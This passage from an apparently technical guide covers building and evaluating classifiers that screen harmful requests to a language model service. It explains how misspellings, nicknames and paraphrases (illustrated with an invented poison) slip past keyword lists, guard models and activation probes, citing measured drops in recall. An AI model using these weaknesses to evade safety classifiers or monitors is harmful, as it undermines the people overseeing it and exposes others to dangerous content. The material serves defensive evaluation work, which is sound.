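The developer should collect the training judgements in rounds, because the language model may be worse at selecting requests than assumed. At the assumed rate, about eight of the first 50 flagged requests should be harmful. If experts find none or only one, the developer should revise the model's instructions before sending the experts the other 250. A result that low would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries if the assumed rate were right. The repeat judgements should also start early. If two experts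 disagree on 15 of the first 50 requests they both judge, they should compare their reasons and clarify the policy. Otherwise, the classifier will learn the interpretation of whichever expert labelled more of the training set.

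## Paraphrases and misspellings

Experts can correct the labels on a few hundred requests, but users can word each of those requests in many other ways. They mistype names, use nicknames, or describe a substance whose name they have forgotten. Some change their wording on purpose to get past a classifier. Developers have to test for that separately, because a classifier that handles ordinary variation well may still fail against someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through.

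### One question in four forms

Four people might ask how to make veltrane, the invented poison, at home. The first uses the name "veltrane", which the dictionary lists. The second has only heard the name and writes "veltrain". The third writes "grey sugar", an invented nickname that the dictionary lacks, and the fourth asks for "the tasteless powder from the spy trial".

Most language models split text into word pieces, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The table shows how the four forms pass through a pipeline that labels unmatched requests harmless. The word pieces and scores are invented.

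| Form | Match | Weak label | Word pieces | Score for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| veltrane | Yes | Harmful | vel, trane | 0.95 |
| veltrain | No | Harmless | vel, train | 0.40 |
| grey sugar | No | Harmless | grey, sugar | 0.03 |
| the tasteless powder from the spy trial | No | Harmless | Ordinary whole words | 0.10 |

An exact search finds only the first form. "Veltrain" is two edits away from the listed name, so a search that allows one edit misses it too. Later steps can still make up for a failed match, because the request is unchanged and the classifier trains on its full text, but the wrong label that follows from the failed match is harder to undo.

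Splitting words into pieces mostly affects the misspelling. A classifier can learn to associate "trane" with harm because it is rare in ordinary text, whereas "train" is common in requests about railways and exercise. The two spellings look almost the same to a reader, but the misspelling gives the model a familiar piece, "vel", and a misleading one, "train". Training on misspelled copies of harmful requests can fix this fairly well, because it teaches the classifier what "vel" followed by "train" can mean.

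The nickname is harder to classify because its word pieces are common and suggest the wrong subject. "How do I make grey sugar at home?" looks like a question about baking. If no training text connects the nickname with the poison, the classifier cannot infer the meaning from this question alone. A longer request that also mentioned symptoms or a victim might provide enough context.

A model can identify the poison from the description only if it learned about the trial during pretraining. The classifier also needs examples in which a description is labeled harmful. A dictionary cannot supply those, so they have to come from experts, a language model's labels or generated requests.

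### How a missed variant does harm twice

On the invented service, 100 harmful requests use a name that the dictionary doesn't list (30 misspellings and 70 synonyms), and another 300 describe an agent without naming it. None of these 400 requests matches the dictionary, so the classifier has fewer positive examples to learn from. If the developer also counts unmatched requests as harmless, all 400 become training examples of harmless requests.

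Labelling the requests that a word list misses as harmless can do more damage than leaving them out of training. Suppose 60 users ask how to keep a vet from finding a poison, all 60 mean harm, and 36 of them use a listed name. If the developer leaves out the other 24, the classifier gets only 36 examples of this wording, but all are labelled harmful, so the wording still indicates harm. If the developer labels the 24 harmless, a classifier that relies on the wording will learn a score of 36/60, or 0.6. A more flexible classifier can do worse by fitting all 60 labels exactly, which only reproduces the word list.

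When someone discovers a new spelling or nickname, the developer should run the updated dictionary over all stored requests. Adding the term only for future requests would leave old examples that contain it labeled harmless in the training data. Lexicons of drug misspellings, such as RedMed, can supply some variants in advance.

### What misspellings cost

Early measurements come from hate speech detection. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, assembled 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. They ran two versions of the language model BERT, trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets, and two commercial products. One of the products, SiftNinja, classified nearly everything as harmless. The other was Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. These are the shares of hateful texts that the remaining three models caught:

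| Hateful text | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expression of hatred | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Letters missing | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% |

All the misspelled texts in HateCheck are hateful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Perspective did best on the misspellings, but it also flagged 84% of the texts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it.

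Later models handle misspellings much better. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports tests of language models given definitions of hate speech but no training examples. Llama 3 missed 5.5% of the texts with missing letters, Flan-T5 missed 18.7% and Mistral missed 24.0%. Newer models still put too much weight on keywords, however. Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that current moderation models tend to treat a slur as hateful even when members of the targeted group have reclaimed it.

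*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how typing slips affect a probe that, like Schwarz's, reads a language model's internal activations. The probe was trained on Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets. When ordinary typing slips were added to the test messages, changing an average of 3.3 characters in each, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. With that drop, the probe would miss 120 more of the invented service's 1,000 harmful requests.

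The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, because most malicious requests still scored above most harmless ones. A developer who checked only the AUROC would hardly notice the change. But a service where harmful requests are rare needs a strict threshold, and at such a threshold the loss was 12 percentage points.

David and colleagues call their mixture of slips a stress test and don't claim that it matches what any group of users types. They cite a finding that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors each input has. Datasets left out of training were a bigger weakness for the probes than typos. When David and colleagues tested five kinds of probe on such datasets, average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 with no typos added.

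Losses are smaller in some other settings. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which tests general text classifiers rather than safety models, reports that typing noise lowered one classifier's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that every language model in the studies it covers did worse on misspelled text.

### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

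In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often rewording alone changes a guard model's classification. They paraphrased language models' answers, not users' requests, so their figures are only indirect evidence about a request classifier.

Pinneri and Louizos started with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote an answer to each prompt and several paraphrases of each answer. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. They also wrote two sets of paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of statements agreeing with the user.

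Each guard gave every version a probability of being safe. Pinneri and Louizos counted a label flip if at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of 0.5 from the original answer. They reported flips separately for answers that the guard had originally rated confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower), confidently safe (0.75 or higher) or somewhere in between. These are the shares of answers with a flip:

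| Guard model | Unsafe | In between | Safe | Average of the three | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
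| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

The averages count the three groups equally, but the groups probably differ greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% is possible only in a group of at least about 1,500 answers, whereas rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% could come from a handful. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B had rated 10 answers unsafe, 30 in between and 1,960 safe. At the rates in the table, about 35 of the 2,000 answers (1.7%) would have a flip, although the three groups average 44.5%. The unsafe group still matters most for security, because each flip there means a reworded version of a blocked answer would get through.

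Some of the flips may also have been correct. One paraphrase raised the safety score from 0.21 to 0.90 by changing "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is narrower. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted, 64% met their standard for equivalent meaning. Requiring at least 98% confidence raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. It was probably right more often on the paraphrases than on the test pairs, because a model had written each paraphrase to keep the meaning.

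### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. For n paraphrases with scores p₁ to pₙ, they choose a common target t and minimise the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The answers don't need labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. The choice of target matters a lot. With the mean as the target, the guards flipped less often, but they drifted towards rating every answer safe, which would eliminate flips entirely, and their accuracy fell. The median had a similar problem.

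Their own method first converts the scores to log-odds and measures how lopsided they are. With Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ for the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the scores fall, the measure is

skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

The target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest (positive skew), the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th, which is slightly cautious, if the scores are roughly symmetrical. For example, five paraphrases with safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.33 and a median of 0.15, but because the skew is positive, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.12.

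With this target, average flip rates fell by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human labels, rose for five of the six guards. The average gain was about 1.6 percentage points; Pinneri and Louizos's figure of about 2.5% is relative to each guard's starting accuracy. Both ShieldGemma models still classified fewer than half of the answers correctly.

They also tested the guards on styles that weren't in the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. Flips became rarer among confidently unsafe answers for all six guards, but more common among confidently safe answers for three. For the larger Granite model, the flip rate among confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. When a safe answer flips, the guard flags it because of its style, so the training can add false positives for people who write in an unusual way.

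The training also changes how well the models' confidence scores match their accuracy. It reduced the mismatch, called calibration error, by 28% and 35% for the two Llama Guard models, but increased it for both Granite models. A developer who uses this method should choose the threshold again after training.

Consistency training can't correct a mistake that all the paraphrases share. If a classifier gives the question about dog food and every rewording of it a 2% probability of harm, the target will also be about 2%, and training will reinforce the mistake.

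### Measurements on reworded requests

The 2026 measurements on requests don't all agree. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested their company's guard model on Russian requests, pairing each harmful one with a harmless one from the same field. The guard missed 4.1% of the harmful requests in their original wording and 30.7% after an informal rewriting, a kind of change it hadn't been trained on. The rewriting also raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 5.3% to 10.7%. The company wrote this test set and used it during development, so the results on the original wording may be too favourable.

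Oblakov and colleagues also compared 15 guards on requests changed in eight ways, some ordinary and some deliberate. Twelve of the guards missed a larger share of harmful requests than with the original wording. The other three, all Llama Guard models, missed a smaller share but flagged more harmless requests. Unfamiliar text seems to make some guards flag more requests and others fewer, so a developer has to measure both missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones to find out how a particular guard responds.

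In contrast, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that rewording a user's English instruction changed each general guard's verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond that guard's own noise. Translation affected small guards more. However, these guards judge an AI agent's next action instead of the request.

Dual-use requests seem especially sensitive to wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gave language models five paraphrases of each dual-use request and judged whether the responses were safe. On average, 53% of the sets of paraphrases got only safe responses, 21% got only unsafe ones, and 25% got a mix. It tested models that answer users, not classifiers that screen requests, and some of the mixed results may not be due to wording, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Still, many of these requests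 seem to lie close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable, where a small change in score can change a classifier's verdict.

### Normalising the text

The simplest remedy is to remove variation from the text before the classifier receives it. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no such step. It flagged 17.3% of harmless requests typed entirely in capitals but only 3.3% of the same requests in lower case, so converting everything to lower case would prevent many of these false positives. It missed 4.6% of harmful requests in lower case, only slightly more than the 4.1% it missed in their original form. Removing accents may also do little harm to accuracy, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports no detectable loss from doing so in Portuguese.

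Correcting the spelling is riskier. A spelling corrector without "veltrane" in its vocabulary might change it to "veteran", so that a correctly spelled request no longer matches the dictionary. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), most of the language models tested gave the standard spelling of every variant they received, but those variants came from everyday English, and the result may not hold for rare technical names.

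The developer can give the corrector the dictionary, but the corrector may then find listed names where there aren't any. Suppose Veltrain is also the name of a cycling app. A program that corrects every word within two edits of a listed name finds 25 of the 30 misspelled harmful requests, along with 425 harmless ones, mostly from cyclists. The dictionary's recall rises from 60% to 62.5%, and its precision falls from 10% to 9.7%. This is reasonable for labelling, but in live screening the service would reject 17 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught.

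Another option is to score both the original and the corrected text and use the higher score. The classifier then still sees a name that the user spelled correctly, even if the corrector changes it. But if scoring each version alone would flag 1% of harmless requests, using the higher score could flag up to 2%.

### Adding misspelled copies

Instead of cleaning the text, the developer can train on misspelled copies of it. The copies have to include harmless requests. Suppose a training set has 600 confirmed harmful requests, all spelled correctly because they matched the dictionary exactly, and 10,000 harmless ones, 400 of which contain a misspelling. If the developer adds one misspelled copy of each harmful request and nothing else, the shares change like this:

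| Training examples | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled correctly | 600 | 9,600 | 5.9% |
| Misspelled | 600 | 400 | 60% |

The classifier can now use bad spelling as a sign of harm, which would make it flag more harmless questions from people who write in a second language or type quickly on a phone. Adding a misspelled copy of every harmless request would bring the share in the second row down to 5.5%, about the same as in the first row. Some of those copies should contain misspelled dictionary names, for example in a question about which treaty banned "veltrain".

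Putting copies on both sides only partly solves the problem. David and colleagues' probe lost 12 percentage points of recall on misspelled messages before they trained it on text with typing slips, and 3.7 points after. A typo disturbs the activations most at the word itself, and the effect largely fades within about ten word pieces. They therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activations there, which reduced the loss to 0.6 points. This method works for probes but not for a classifier that reads only the text.

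Oblakov and colleagues added altered versions of both harmless and harmful examples to their training set, where they made up about 8% of the data. These helped most with the kinds of alteration they reproduced accurately. An early version of the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests with one particular alteration, because the training data had imitated it incorrectly. After they corrected the imitation and rebalanced the data, the guard missed 12.5%, though the two versions also differed in other ways. Over six rounds of added data, the guard repeatedly either caught more altered harmful requests but flagged more altered harmless ones, or flagged fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones. They couldn't tell whether better data or a larger model would remove this trade-off.

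Leaving noise out of training can also reduce accuracy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares a classifier trained further on clean text with one that had no such training. The further-trained classifier was 1.2 to 2.3 points more accurate on clean text, but on noisy text it ranged from 0.5 points more accurate to 2.7 points less accurate.

### Adding paraphrases and translations

The developer needs paraphrases that replace the name with a synonym or a description, because misspelled copies don't help with "grey sugar" or the powder from the spy trial. The easiest way to get them is to have a language model reword the confirmed harmful requests, much as O'Brien and colleagues had one rewrite scientific papers as lectures and exams. Deleting listed words also hides the name, but a paraphrase replaces it with something a user might write.

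Each paraphrase keeps the label of the original request, so the label is wrong if the paraphrase changes the purpose. For example, "How do I make veltrane at home?" might become "What would happen if someone made veltrane at home?" A worried neighbour could ask the second question, and labelling it harmful would teach the classifier to flag it. If the developer makes five paraphrases of each of the 600 confirmed requests and one in ten changes the purpose, 300 labels will be wrong. Checking all 3,000 paraphrases at a minute each takes 50 hours. Checking a sample of 300 takes five hours and shows whether the instructions to the language model need fixing.

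Consistency training is vulnerable to the same mistake. If the paraphrase judge accepts "How does veltrane poisoning kill?" and "How do doctors stop veltrane poisoning from killing?" as equivalent, the training pulls their scores together, and the second question scores too high. Giving the judge examples of similarly worded questions with different purposes, marked as pairs to reject, helps prevent this.

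A language model can use only the synonyms it has learned and tends to write more neatly than people do, so the developer should test with wording from real people. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that moderation models scored 0.92 on average on GPT HateCheck, a synthetic test set. The best model in its comparison scored 0.85 on HateCheck, which people wrote.

Translations extend the same idea to other languages, but spelling varies differently in each. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin because the English ones didn't suit those scripts. A developer also needs reviewers who know the local nicknames. If a program translates "blue kettle" literally into French, the classifier is trained on an example labelled harmful that looks like a question about kitchenware. The developer should translate harmless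 requests too, to avoid the problem that HaloGuard's early version had with non-Latin script.

### Reading letters or meaning

Some models read individual letters instead of word pieces. The words "veltrane" and "veltrain" begin with the same six letters, so what such a model learns about one should partly carry over to the other. Reading letters takes more computation, since the question about making veltrane has 31 characters and perhaps ten word pieces. It can also raise false positives, because harmless names may share those letters, as the cycling app's does. It doesn't help with synonyms or descriptions, and letters reveal little about what the user wants, as Schwarz's character classifier showed.

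Of these remedies, only a pretrained model that represents meaning could handle all four forms without an example of each. It can connect a description to a poison if it learned about both in pretraining, but it won't recognize a nickname invented after that. It can also mistake a harmless subject for a related harmful one. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), which describes a system that compares requests with stored examples, reports false alarms on harmless prompts with technical terms such as "bomb calorimeter", an instrument that measures the heat given off by burning.

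General guard models may lack the specialist knowledge needed to judge requests in technical fields. In 2026, the company LatchBio ran its own small test of six openly available guards, using 33 biology tasks designed to be dangerous and 40 routine research tasks. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the guard that caught the largest share of the dangerous tasks flagged 76% of them, but also 55% of the routine ones. A flag from that guard therefore multiplies the odds that a task is dangerous by only about 1.4. Another guard flagged 9% of the dangerous tasks and 12% of the routine ones, so its flags slightly lowered the odds that a task was dangerous. With so few tasks, the first guard's true false positive rate on such research could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%, and even 40% would be far too high for a laboratory that relied on a service using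 it. The results also may not apply to ordinary chat requests, which would not include the long data files that many of the tasks did.

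## Estimating what the whole system misses

Once the dictionary and the classifier are working, the developer needs to know how many harmful requests get past both. The easiest test uses the dictionary to label the test set, which is circular. Every request labelled harmful then contains a listed term, so the dictionary's measured recall is 100%.

Having people check the matches doesn't solve this. On the invented service, reviewers would confirm 600 of the 6,000 matches, and the dictionary found all 600. The other 400 harmful requests would still count as harmless, which can lead the developer to choose the worse of two classifiers:

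| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches, of 600 matched harmful requests | 570 | 540 |
| Catches, of 400 unmatched harmful requests | 20 | 300 |
| Recall on the circular test | 95% | 90% |
| True recall | 59% | 84% |

The test also counts classifier B's 300 extra catches as false positives, so B seems to have lower recall and to flag more harmless requests.

A milder version of the mistake is to pool the requests that any detector flagged and have people judge only those, so the recall estimate leaves out harmful requests that every detector missed. The dictionary and classifier B together find 900 harmful requests, so B's recall appears to be 840 out of 900, or 93%, when it is really 84%.

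### How lawyers misjudged a keyword search

People who use a word list can badly overestimate its recall. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this on nearly 40,000 documents that lawyers needed to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The search software, IBM's STAIRS, found documents containing chosen words or word combinations. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches and revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

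Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the requests. Average recall was 20%, and individual searches ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Average precision was 79%, which helps to explain the lawyers' confidence, because most of the documents they saw were relevant and they never saw the relevant ones that the searches missed.

The searches failed mainly because people wrote about the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about one accident, but some of the people involved called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". For one request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. One technical system had at least five names across the files. Tracing those names took more than 40 hours, and the researchers stopped only because they ran out of time.

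The lawyers did little better when they ran the searches themselves. On five requests, their recall averaged 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software did have the usual remedies for missed documents. Salton (1986), responding to the study, describes how STAIRS could shorten words to match different endings and apply lists of synonyms, though the user had to supply the synonyms.

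Blair and Maron looked for missed documents by taking random samples from the parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain them. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. The study didn't count any relevant documents missed elsewhere in the collection, so true recall was no higher than the published figures. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

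The study covers one lawsuit and one old search program that required exact words. A request classifier trained on a dictionary's matches may do better than the dictionary. But like the lawyers, a developer who reads only flagged requests has no evidence about the unflagged ones.

### Sampling the requests that nobody flagged

The most direct way to estimate the misses is to read a random sample of unmatched requests. On the invented service, a sample of 10,000 contains about four harmful requests and takes 167 hours to read at a minute each. If an expert finds four, the estimate is 4 × 99.4, or about 400 missed requests, because each sampled request represents 99.4 unmatched ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 110 to 1,020 missed requests, which puts the dictionary's recall between 37% and 85%. Narrowing the interval to within 20% of the estimate would require finding about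 96 harmful requests, which means reading about 240,000 requests over 4,000 hours.

Finding nothing is informative too, provided that the sample is large. If a share p of the unmatched requests is harmful, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the developer checks 10,000 requests and finds none harmful, up to 0.03% of the 994,000, or about 300 requests, could still be harmful. To show that the dictionary had missed no more than 100, the developer would need to check nearly 30,000 requests and find none harmful.

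Labeling mistakes matter more than usual because harmful requests are so rare in the sample. An expert who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful will report about 14 harmful requests in a sample of 10,000 instead of four, which raises the estimate from 400 to about 1,400. A second person should therefore check every request the expert labels harmful, which takes only a few minutes. Harmful requests that the expert labeled harmless are harder to correct, because finding them would mean rereading the whole sample.

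#### Sampling by score

The developer can find more harmful requests with the same effort by sampling more heavily from those a classifier scores highly. Suppose a classifier divides the unmatched requests into three score bands and experts judge 2,000 of them. The developer doesn't know the numbers in the third column.

| Score | Requests | Harmful | Sampled | Expected finds | Requests represented by each |
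|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 40 | 5 |
| Middle | 42,000 | 140 | 600 | 2 | 70 |
| Low | 950,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 950 |

The experts find about 42 harmful requests, whereas a plain random sample of 2,000 would contain about 0.8. But 42 out of 2,000 is 2.1%, and applying that share to all 994,000 requests would give nearly 21,000 missed ones. The sample deliberately contains too many high-scoring requests, so the developer has to reweight it. If πᵢ is the probability of selecting request i, then

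estimated number missed = Σ 1 / πᵢ,

added up over the harmful requests in the sample. A find in the high band counts as 5 and one in the middle band as 70, so the usual estimate is 40 × 5 + 2 × 70 = 340.

This estimate is below the true 400 because the low band usually produces no finds. About 6% of the time it produces one, which adds 950 and raises the estimate to nearly 1,300. The mean estimate over many repetitions is 400, but a single estimate is usually somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

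Score-based sampling also does little to limit the worst case. If a sample of 1,000 low-scoring requests contains no harmful ones, up to 0.3% of that band could still be harmful, or 2,850 requests. A plain random sample of 2,000 with no harmful requests would give a limit of about 1,500 for all the unmatched requests, because nearly all of the sample would come from the low band. The developer should sample high-scoring requests to find examples and estimate the more recognisable misses, but spend a large part of the budget on low-scoring ones if the aim is to rule out a large hidden group of harmful requests.

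Leaving out the low band altogether would repeat the limitation of Blair and Maron's method, and the estimated recall would again be only an upper bound. A classifier trained on dictionary labels makes this worse, because the low band may contain nearly every request that describes a poison without naming it.

### A worked check on biology preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used a word list and a language model to look for dual-use research on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. (This Sharma is not the lead author of the paper on Anthropic's classifiers.) They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers for terms from US and Australia Group lists, and 2,361 papers matched.

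GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work extends the range of species that a pathogen can infect. It scored each paper in three separate runs, and Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the other matches are similar, the list matched about 548 such papers in total.

To check the method, they also scored 500 random papers that the list hadn't matched. The average score over all 17 criteria was only 0.020, but they don't report how many of the 500 reached the flagging threshold, and the average doesn't settle it. An average of 0.020 adds up to 170 points (500 × 17 × 0.020), and a paper needs only 3 points on one criterion, so as many as 56 of the 500 could have reached it. The number makes a great difference to the estimate for all 50,352 unmatched papers:

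| Flagged among the 500 | Estimated number missed | Share that the list found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 300 | At least 64% |
| 5 | About 500 | 52% |
| 56 | About 5,600 | 9% |

The last row is an extreme case, because it would require 56 papers to score 3 on a single criterion and every other score to be almost zero. But even the best case allows for about 300 missed papers, compared with 548 found. If the model scored 2,700 unmatched papers and flagged none, that limit would fall to about 55. Since the model reads only titles and abstracts, scoring all 50,352 might be practical, and would remove the sampling error.

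The check is also slightly circular. Sharma and colleagues expected the unmatched papers to contain nothing worth flagging because they contained no listed terms, and took the low average score as a sign that the method worked. By that reasoning, a high score on an unmatched paper would look like a model error, although it could equally be due to a term missing from the list.

The limit of 300 refers to papers that the model would flag, which may differ from those that experts would consider worrying. No large panel of people checked the scores, and Sharma and colleagues say that a flag doesn't mean a paper is dangerous. The model also disagreed with itself between runs. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

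α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual standard is 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.332, for routes to making or acquiring an agent, to 0.797, for making a pathogen more harmful. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding.

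A second model, GPT-OSS 120B, ranged from 0.248 to 0.835 between its own runs. It also gave the matched papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.162 from GPT-4.1, so a threshold of 3 is much stricter with GPT-OSS 120B. The paper doesn't make clear which model scored the 500 unmatched papers. By contrast, when Blair and Maron gave the lawyers some of the same documents again without telling them, the lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent.

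### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two detectors. Suppose the dictionary finds 600 harmful requests and a second detector finds 500, with 300 in common. The second detector found half of the dictionary's 600, so its recall appears to be 50%, and its 500 finds would then be half of all harmful requests. With n₁ and n₂ for the two numbers of finds and m for the overlap,

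estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

Together, the two detectors have found 800 distinct requests, which leaves an estimated 200 that both missed. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read a random sample, but people do have to confirm that each request the detectors found is harmful.

The estimate is correct only if the detectors are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to catch a harmful request whether or not the dictionary caught it. But detectors usually find the same easy cases. If both detectors catch 400 of the same requests instead of 300, the estimate falls to 600 × 500 / 400 = 750. Together they have found 700, so the developer would conclude that they missed only 50, when they actually missed 300. The dictionary's recall would appear to be 80% instead of 60%. The margin of error would not reveal this bias, because it reflects only chance,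 which shifts the original estimate of 1,000 by about 50 either way.

We can see where the bias comes from by separating the 700 harmful requests that name an agent from the 300 that only describe one. The dictionary catches 600 of the first kind and none of the second. Suppose the second detector catches 480 that name an agent and 20 that describe one. Even if the two detectors are independent among requests that name an agent, both will catch about 411 of the same requests, and the estimated total will be about 730. That is close to the number of requests that name an agent, because both detectors miss nearly all the requests that only describe one.

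If the second detector instead caught half of each kind, both detectors would catch 300 of the same requests and the estimate would be correct, even though the dictionary can't catch any descriptions. One detector can therefore miss a whole kind of harmful request as long as the other catches every kind at the same rate. A random sample meets this condition by design, but a classifier trained on the dictionary's labels almost certainly doesn't. A detector that works from user reports or account behaviour may come closer, since it doesn't depend on the wording of each request.

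The second detector must also run on all the traffic. If the developer runs it mainly on requests that the dictionary missed, the two detectors will find few of the same requests and the estimate will be too high. With 200 requests in common, for example, the estimate would be 1,500. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If it is well above the number already found, the system is probably missing a lot, but a low estimate may only mean that both detectors miss the same kinds of requests.

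### Recall of a live system

When a live system uses several stages, the developer needs the recall of all of them together. With the dictionary as a gate, only matching requests reach the classifier. If the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones, as the language model did in the earlier example, the system's recall is

0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

Improving the classifier to 99% would raise the total only to 59.4%, and a perfect classifier would raise it only to 60%. Blair and Maron give a more extreme example of the same multiplication. If a search requires five words, and the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, the search finds 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents.

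The figures can be multiplied only if the 95% was measured on harmful requests that passed the gate. A classifier may do better on these than on harmful requests in general, because they contain recognisable names. The safest way to measure the whole system is to send one set of harmful requests, collected without the dictionary, through every stage in order. If the system catches all 60 requests in such a set, the 3/n rule implies that it probably misses no more than 5% of requests like them.

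#### Using a match as evidence

A gate treats every request without a match as harmless. The alternative is to run the classifier on every request and use a match as one of several signals. On the invented service, a match multiplies the odds of harm by 111, but the lack of a match divides them by only about 2.5, because 40% of harmful requests don't match.

One way to use this evidence is to set a low threshold for matched requests and a much stricter one for the rest. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless matches and 0.1% of harmless unmatched requests, and the stricter threshold lets it catch only half of the unmatched harmful ones:

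| | Dictionary as a gate | Dictionary as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the classifier reads | 6,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 570 | 770 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 540 | 1,534 |
| Recall | 57% | 77% |
| Precision | 51% | 33% |

The extra 200 catches come with about 1,000 more false alarms and much more computing. The amount of computing depends on the size of the classifier. If a small classifier screens all the traffic first, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the developer may not need the dictionary as a gate.

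The effect of a shared blind spot also depends on how the stages are connected. In the capture-recapture example with 300 common finds, a system catches 800 harmful requests if it acts when either detector flags a request, and 300 if it acts only when both do. If the detectors instead share 400 of their finds, the first total falls to 700 and the second rises to 400.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

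A gate can work well if it checks for a broad enough category. OpenAI's safety report for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and other tools, describes two monitors that were running on all of the product's traffic in July 2025. A fast topic classifier flags messages and answers about biology. A reasoning model then compares the flagged text with a list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see the answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for training documents has the same two-stage design.

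OpenAI published these results:

| Monitor | Task | Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology or not | Resembles real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Dangerous biology or not | Deliberately difficult cases, labelled by experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

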